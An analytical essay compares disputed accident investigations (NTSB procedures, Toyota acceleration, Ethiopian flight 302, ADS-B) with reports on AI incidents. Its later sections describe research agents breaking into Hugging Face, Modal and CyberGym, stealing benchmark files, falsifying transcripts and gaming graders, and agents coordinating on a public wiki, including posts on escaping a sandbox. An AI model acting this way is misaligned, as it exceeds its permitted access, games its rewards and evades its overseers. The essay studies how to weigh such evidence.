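| The recommendations | The remedy costs too much or would not work | Evidence about the remedy, and then a political decision |

Critics can easily challenge a finding by questioning the investigators' independence, but it is also easy to give these challenges too much weight. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check a finding, but the finding may still be right.

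### Formal routes

Parties to an NTSB investigation can propose findings before the Board votes, but they cannot edit the Board's draft analysis. The Board publishes the proposed findings, so a reader can compare the manufacturer's account of a crash with that of the pilots' union.

Under the international rules in Annex 13, the state running the investigation sends its draft report to the other states that took part, which normally have 60 days to comment. The investigating state must then either amend the report to include the substance of their comments or, if the commenting states wish, append the comments. In a British public inquiry, the chair must warn people before criticising them significantly in a report and give them a reasonable chance to respond.

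Investigators also disagree among themselves, and NTSB members may publish concurring or dissenting statements. After a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people, the Board's chairman, Deborah Hersman, accepted the probable cause but argued that pilot fatigue had contributed. Her colleagues had the same evidence about how little the pilots had slept, but disagreed with her about whether fatigue had affected the flight.

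After publication, a party to the investigation or anyone else with a direct interest can petition the NTSB to reconsider its findings. The petition must offer new evidence or show that the Board made a mistake, and the Board will not reconsider arguments it has already considered. The Board can also revise a report without a petition. In 1992 it could not explain why a United Airlines Boeing 737 had crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991. It issued a new report in 2001, after work on a later crash had persuaded it that a jammed valve had probably moved the rudder the opposite way from the pilots' command.

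Going to court is much less promising. In 2015 a federal appeals court refused to review the Board's finding against a pilot who had died in a crash in Indiana. Her father had petitioned the Board and lost. The court held that it could review only findings with legal consequences, and that the Board's had none, partly because the law keeps Board reports out of damages suits.

AI investigations have no comparable procedure. METR and OpenAI each reported on the Hugging Face attack, and neither report has the other side's objections attached.

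### Toyota's unintended acceleration

In the late 2000s, many Toyota drivers complained that their cars had accelerated by themselves. Toyota recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and some pedals could stick. Critics also suspected the electronics. In these cars, sensors measure the pedal's position and a computer controls how far the throttle opens. Under pressure from Congress, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA to investigate.

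NASA published its study in February 2011. Two years later, in the Oklahoma case *Bookout v. Toyota*, software experts hired by the plaintiffs gave a very different account. The plaintiffs' main witness on the code was Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in software built into machines.

| | NASA | Barr's team |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About ten months | About 18 months with access to the code |
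| Code | More than 280,000 lines, mainly from the 2005 Camry | Code from several models, including, Barr testified, a monitoring chip whose code NASA had not seen |
| Tests | Software analysis, circuit tests and exposure to electromagnetic interference | Software analysis, and tests in which engineers deliberately corrupted the memory of running cars |
| Conclusion | Found no electronic fault that would explain dangerous high-speed acceleration | Found that corrupted memory could leave the throttle open, and that the safeguards would not reliably catch it |

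Barr's explanation centred on one of the tasks, the small programs that share the engine computer. This task calculated the throttle angle, among other jobs. If a single bit of memory changed, the operating system could stop running the task while the rest of the engine computer carried on. The throttle might then stay where it was when the driver lifted her foot. A separate safeguard was supposed to detect tasks that had stopped, but Barr testified that it could miss this one.

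The two teams also started from different facts. NASA understood from Toyota that the main processor's memory could detect and correct errors, but Barr testified that the 2005 Camry's memory could not. Toyota had put peak use of the stack, a region of working memory, at 41% of the space available, while Barr calculated 94%, not counting some code that could use still more. A stack that overflows can overwrite neighbouring data. An analyst who believed Toyota's figures would have had much less reason to worry about memory corruption.

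NASA wrote that its failure to prove the electronics had caused unintended acceleration did not clear them. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a fault occurs once in ten million hours of driving. A 10,000-hour test would have about a 0.1% chance of catching it, but in a million cars each driven 400 hours a year, it would occur about 40 times a year.

Evidence that a fault is possible does not establish that it caused a particular crash. NHTSA examined crash recorders from 58 Toyotas whose drivers reported unintended acceleration, and 35 recorded no braking. This suggested that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal, but the recorders got their data from the cars' own computers, so they were not fully independent evidence of driver error.

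In September 2007, Jean Bookout could not stop her 2005 Camry as she left an Oklahoma highway, and it ran into an embankment. She was injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Long skid marks supported her account that she had tried to brake. Toyota argued that she had pressed the accelerator by mistake, and that nobody had shown that the alleged software fault occurred in her car. The fault Barr described would have left no record after the engine computer restarted.

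On 24 October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. It also found that the company had acted with reckless disregard, which allowed punitive damages, but the two sides settled before the jury could set them. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed the expert evidence.

The jurors decided that a defect in the car had more likely than not caused this crash. They did not have to identify the bit that changed or estimate how often this happened in other cars, and they did not find that NASA was wrong to report finding no such fault. Toyota later set up a process to settle hundreds of similar claims. In 2014 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a federal criminal case, but that case concerned misleading statements about the mats and sticking pedals, so it doesn't resolve the argument over software either.

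Barr's work is stronger than NASA's on what the code could do, since his team had longer to study it and corrected some of NASA's assumptions. The people who paid him wanted to win a lawsuit, which is more reason to be cautious about his inference that a software failure caused Bookout's crash than about measurements such as the program's memory use. He had no direct record of what caused the crash.

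### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

The investigators of the flight 302 crash agreed about the main cause but argued over what else belonged in the report. The plane, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. Another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia five months earlier.

Both aircraft had a system called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On flight 302, the sensor on the left side of the nose began giving wildly wrong readings just after take-off. MCAS relied on that one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew cut power to the system, as Boeing had instructed after the Indonesian crash, but they could not adjust the tail by hand. When they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

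Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its final report in December 2022. It named repeated MCAS commands, caused by false sensor readings, as the most probable cause of the crash. It attributed the sensor's failure to electrical problems, which it linked to production defects. The contributing factors it listed mostly concerned Boeing's design and what the company had told pilots.

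The NTSB had taken part because the United States designed and built the aircraft. It agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected to two omissions:

- It thought that the crew's handling of the engines and the electric trim, which adjusts the tail, belonged in the probable cause. The engines had stayed at take-off power, and the resulting speed made the tail very hard to adjust by hand.
- It concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the vane that measures the angle of the airflow. It based this on the flight recorder data. The Ethiopian investigators had found no physical trace of a bird.

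France's BEA, which had read out the flight recorders for the Ethiopian investigators, also thought their report paid too little attention to the crew, particularly how they worked together between take-off and the first MCAS command.

The NTSB complained that Ethiopia had linked to an outdated version of the American comments instead of appending the final version, as international rules require. It published the final comments on its own website within days of the report. BEA published its objections in January 2023. The rules give ICAO no practical way to make a state add an appendix, so publishing separately was the best remedy available, but readers of only the official report may never learn the full extent of the disagreement.

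Critics could point to an interest on each side. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, and a US agency, though not the NTSB, had certified the aircraft. BEA's position is useful here because it had no obvious national reason to spread the blame beyond Boeing. France is home to much of Airbus, Boeing's main rival.

The American and French objection about the crew is persuasive, because reducing power could have made the aircraft easier to recover. The crew's actions therefore pass the counterfactual test, but they do not excuse a system that let one bad sensor repeatedly push the nose down. The dispute over whether a bird broke the sensor matters more to the companies that made the sensor and the wiring than it does for preventing another MCAS crash, because the aircraft had to be able to survive a failed sensor whatever the cause.

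### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Better records could settle some of the factual disagreements between OpenAI and METR, including how far the agents succeeded in falsifying their transcripts. In one test that METR found, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI's August technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both accounts could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. OpenAI could check this by comparing the altered entries with the graders' logs.

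OpenAI's and METR's timelines also differ by about seven hours. OpenAI puts the first message on the rebuilt board at 16:01 on 8 July, in a table labelled UTC, while METR puts the start of the main board at about 23:00 UTC. California is seven hours behind UTC in summer, so OpenAI's figure may be a local time that was never converted. OpenAI may also be counting an earlier message. The difference matters little to the explanation of the attack, but an outside reader cannot tell which time is right.

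OpenAI's disagreement with METR and Redwood about the agents' motive is harder to resolve. In July OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents, which could already produce the flags, mainly wanted to understand the automated scorer.

OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ in how they present its later position. In the technical report, OpenAI still writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal a solution. In the accompanying article, it calls looking up solutions "a primary driver", but adds that, in many cases, beliefs about the grader kept agents working on the attack days after they had found the correct flag. OpenAI therefore accepts much of METR's explanation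 in the article but shows little sign of this in the technical report.

Some of the agents' behaviour fits OpenAI's account. On 9 July an agent broke into an application on Modal in case an earlier agent had solved its task there. Agents later copied private files from CyberGym, a related benchmark, including one of 731 megabytes. OpenAI also reviewed how the research model behind most of the attack was trained. It found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had increased over time, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward.

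Other evidence fits METR's account better. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents were already confident that their own task was impossible, so they had little reason to expect a solution to exist. METR also found that by 10 July, the day before the break-in at Hugging Face's servers began, most messages on the board were about ways to fool the scorer.

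The stolen benchmark files do not show whether the agents wanted working solutions or clues about how the scorer had judged them, because a record of another agent's run might contain both. OpenAI's training evidence makes it plausible that the model had a habit of stealing answers, but it could still have had a different aim in July. METR's conclusion relies heavily on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and on another model's summaries of it. On the published evidence, the search for solutions explains the early activity reasonably well, but METR's explanation fits the main attack better.

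One obvious experiment would not decide between the two. Investigators could tell the agents that the flag alone was enough and see whether they still attacked. But agents that knew this would need neither a solution nor a way to deceive the scorer, so both explanations predict that the attack would stop. These tests would be more informative:

- Investigators could examine which files the agents searched for. An agent looking for a solution needs files about its own task, while one studying the scorer can learn from almost any run. The people or models sorting the searches should not see the agents' stated reasons.
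- They could replay the attack after giving agents the code of a scorer that really does check their method. Agents that wanted to understand the scorer should then have much less reason to break into Hugging Face.
- On tasks that have a known solution, they could give agents that solution and see whether they still tried to study the scorer.

OpenAI or a researcher with the transcripts could do the first test now. The second and third need the research model, which OpenAI has locked away. The third also would not reproduce the impossible tasks that seem to have driven the attack.

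What the agents were trying to do affects the choice of remedy. Keeping solutions off the internet would help if agents were stealing them, but would do little if they were trying to fool a scorer they had misunderstood. OpenAI plans to reward models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely, which could help in either case.

### Attributing the German wiki posts

In late August 2026, independent researchers found thousands of strange messages on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, then roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. AI agents were using it to share answers to timed research tasks, and some posts explained how to escape a sandbox.

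The researchers, led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, had no access to OpenAI's logs. They linked the posts to the company using several clues:

- Some of the agents had names such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
- On 21 June, visitors using OpenAI's own network in San Francisco began browsing the site as a person would, and the editing stopped the next day.

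The first two clues are weak by themselves, because anyone can choose a username and Azure rents computers to a huge number of customers. The visits are more specific, but they could also have happened because outsiders sent OpenAI a link to the strange posts. Together, the clues were a good reason to ask OpenAI, but they could not prove which company's agents had written a given message.

On 5 September, the day after the researchers published their report, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, Satter reported for Reuters. Company officials had known about the German activity for weeks. If the June visitors were employees looking into the posts, somebody at OpenAI had known for more than two months.

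A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and would not have belonged in a report on it. The distinction is reasonable, but in both events agents used someone else's software as a message board. An investigator studying why agents cooperate without permission would want to examine the two together. OpenAI said it had treated the wiki posts as a research matter and the Hugging Face attack as a security incident, which helps explain why it disclosed them so differently.

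Despite the confirmation, published accounts differ on how long the editing lasted. SiliconANGLE's dates put it between 24 May and 22 June, about four weeks. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives six weeks, and Fortune (2026) gives roughly two months. The longer periods may include failed attempts or posts on other sites, but the accounts do not make this clear.

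Researchers have also linked the same group of agents to other sites, according to a later article in Fortune (2026). These include a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited almost 30 times between May and July, and text-sharing sites where they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. OpenAI's general admission about wikis makes these links more believable, but each site still needs its own evidence, because another developer's agents might behave the same way or copy the names they found.

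On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Researchers could check their attributions against regular disclosures, but an outsider would still have trouble disproving a developer's denial, because the developer has the logs that link an agent to its posts.

### When the recommendation fails

Sometimes nobody seriously disputes a finding, but the recommended change still does not happen. One example is the NTSB's recommendations on ADS-B, a system that lets aircraft broadcast their positions. The FAA requires most aircraft near busy US airports to have ADS-B Out, which sends the signal. It does not require ADS-B In, which receives signals from other aircraft and can warn pilots about them.

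The Board had called for wider use of ADS-B In well before the 2025 collision near Washington. In 2021, for example, it recommended the equipment for sightseeing flights in busy areas after two floatplanes collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing six people.

In the Washington investigation, the NTSB simulated the alerts the airliner's crew would have heard with ADS-B In. The first would have come 59 seconds before the collision and the second 35 seconds before, according to a letter and statement from the NTSB (2026). The warning system already on board alerted them about 20 seconds before. The simulation does not establish that the crew would have avoided the helicopter, but the extra time and the spoken direction would have made it easier to find.

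Two bills in Congress took up the matter. In December 2025 the Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. The Defense Department then withdrew its support, citing cost and security. In February 2026 the bill won a majority in the House but not the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. On 26 February the NTSB told House leaders that it could not support the House's own bill, the ALERT Act, as introduced, partly because the bill did not require ADS-B In wherever aircraft must have ADS-B Out.

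The objection led House committee leaders to meet with the Board and revise the bill. In late March the Board announced that the new text would address its recommendations once the agencies had completed the required actions (NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026)). At that point the ALERT Act was on its way to the House floor, but neither it nor the ROTOR Act had become law, and the two chambers still had to reconcile the bills.

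The objections about cost and military security concern who should pay for the equipment and when military aircraft may keep their positions private. Congress has to decide those questions, and the objections are not evidence that the NTSB misunderstood the collision. An accident board can estimate how much warning a device would have given, but it has no special authority over the defence budget. It can, however, keep a weaker bill from being mistaken for full implementation of its advice, as the NTSB did by publishing a side-by-side comparison of its recommendations and the ALERT Act.
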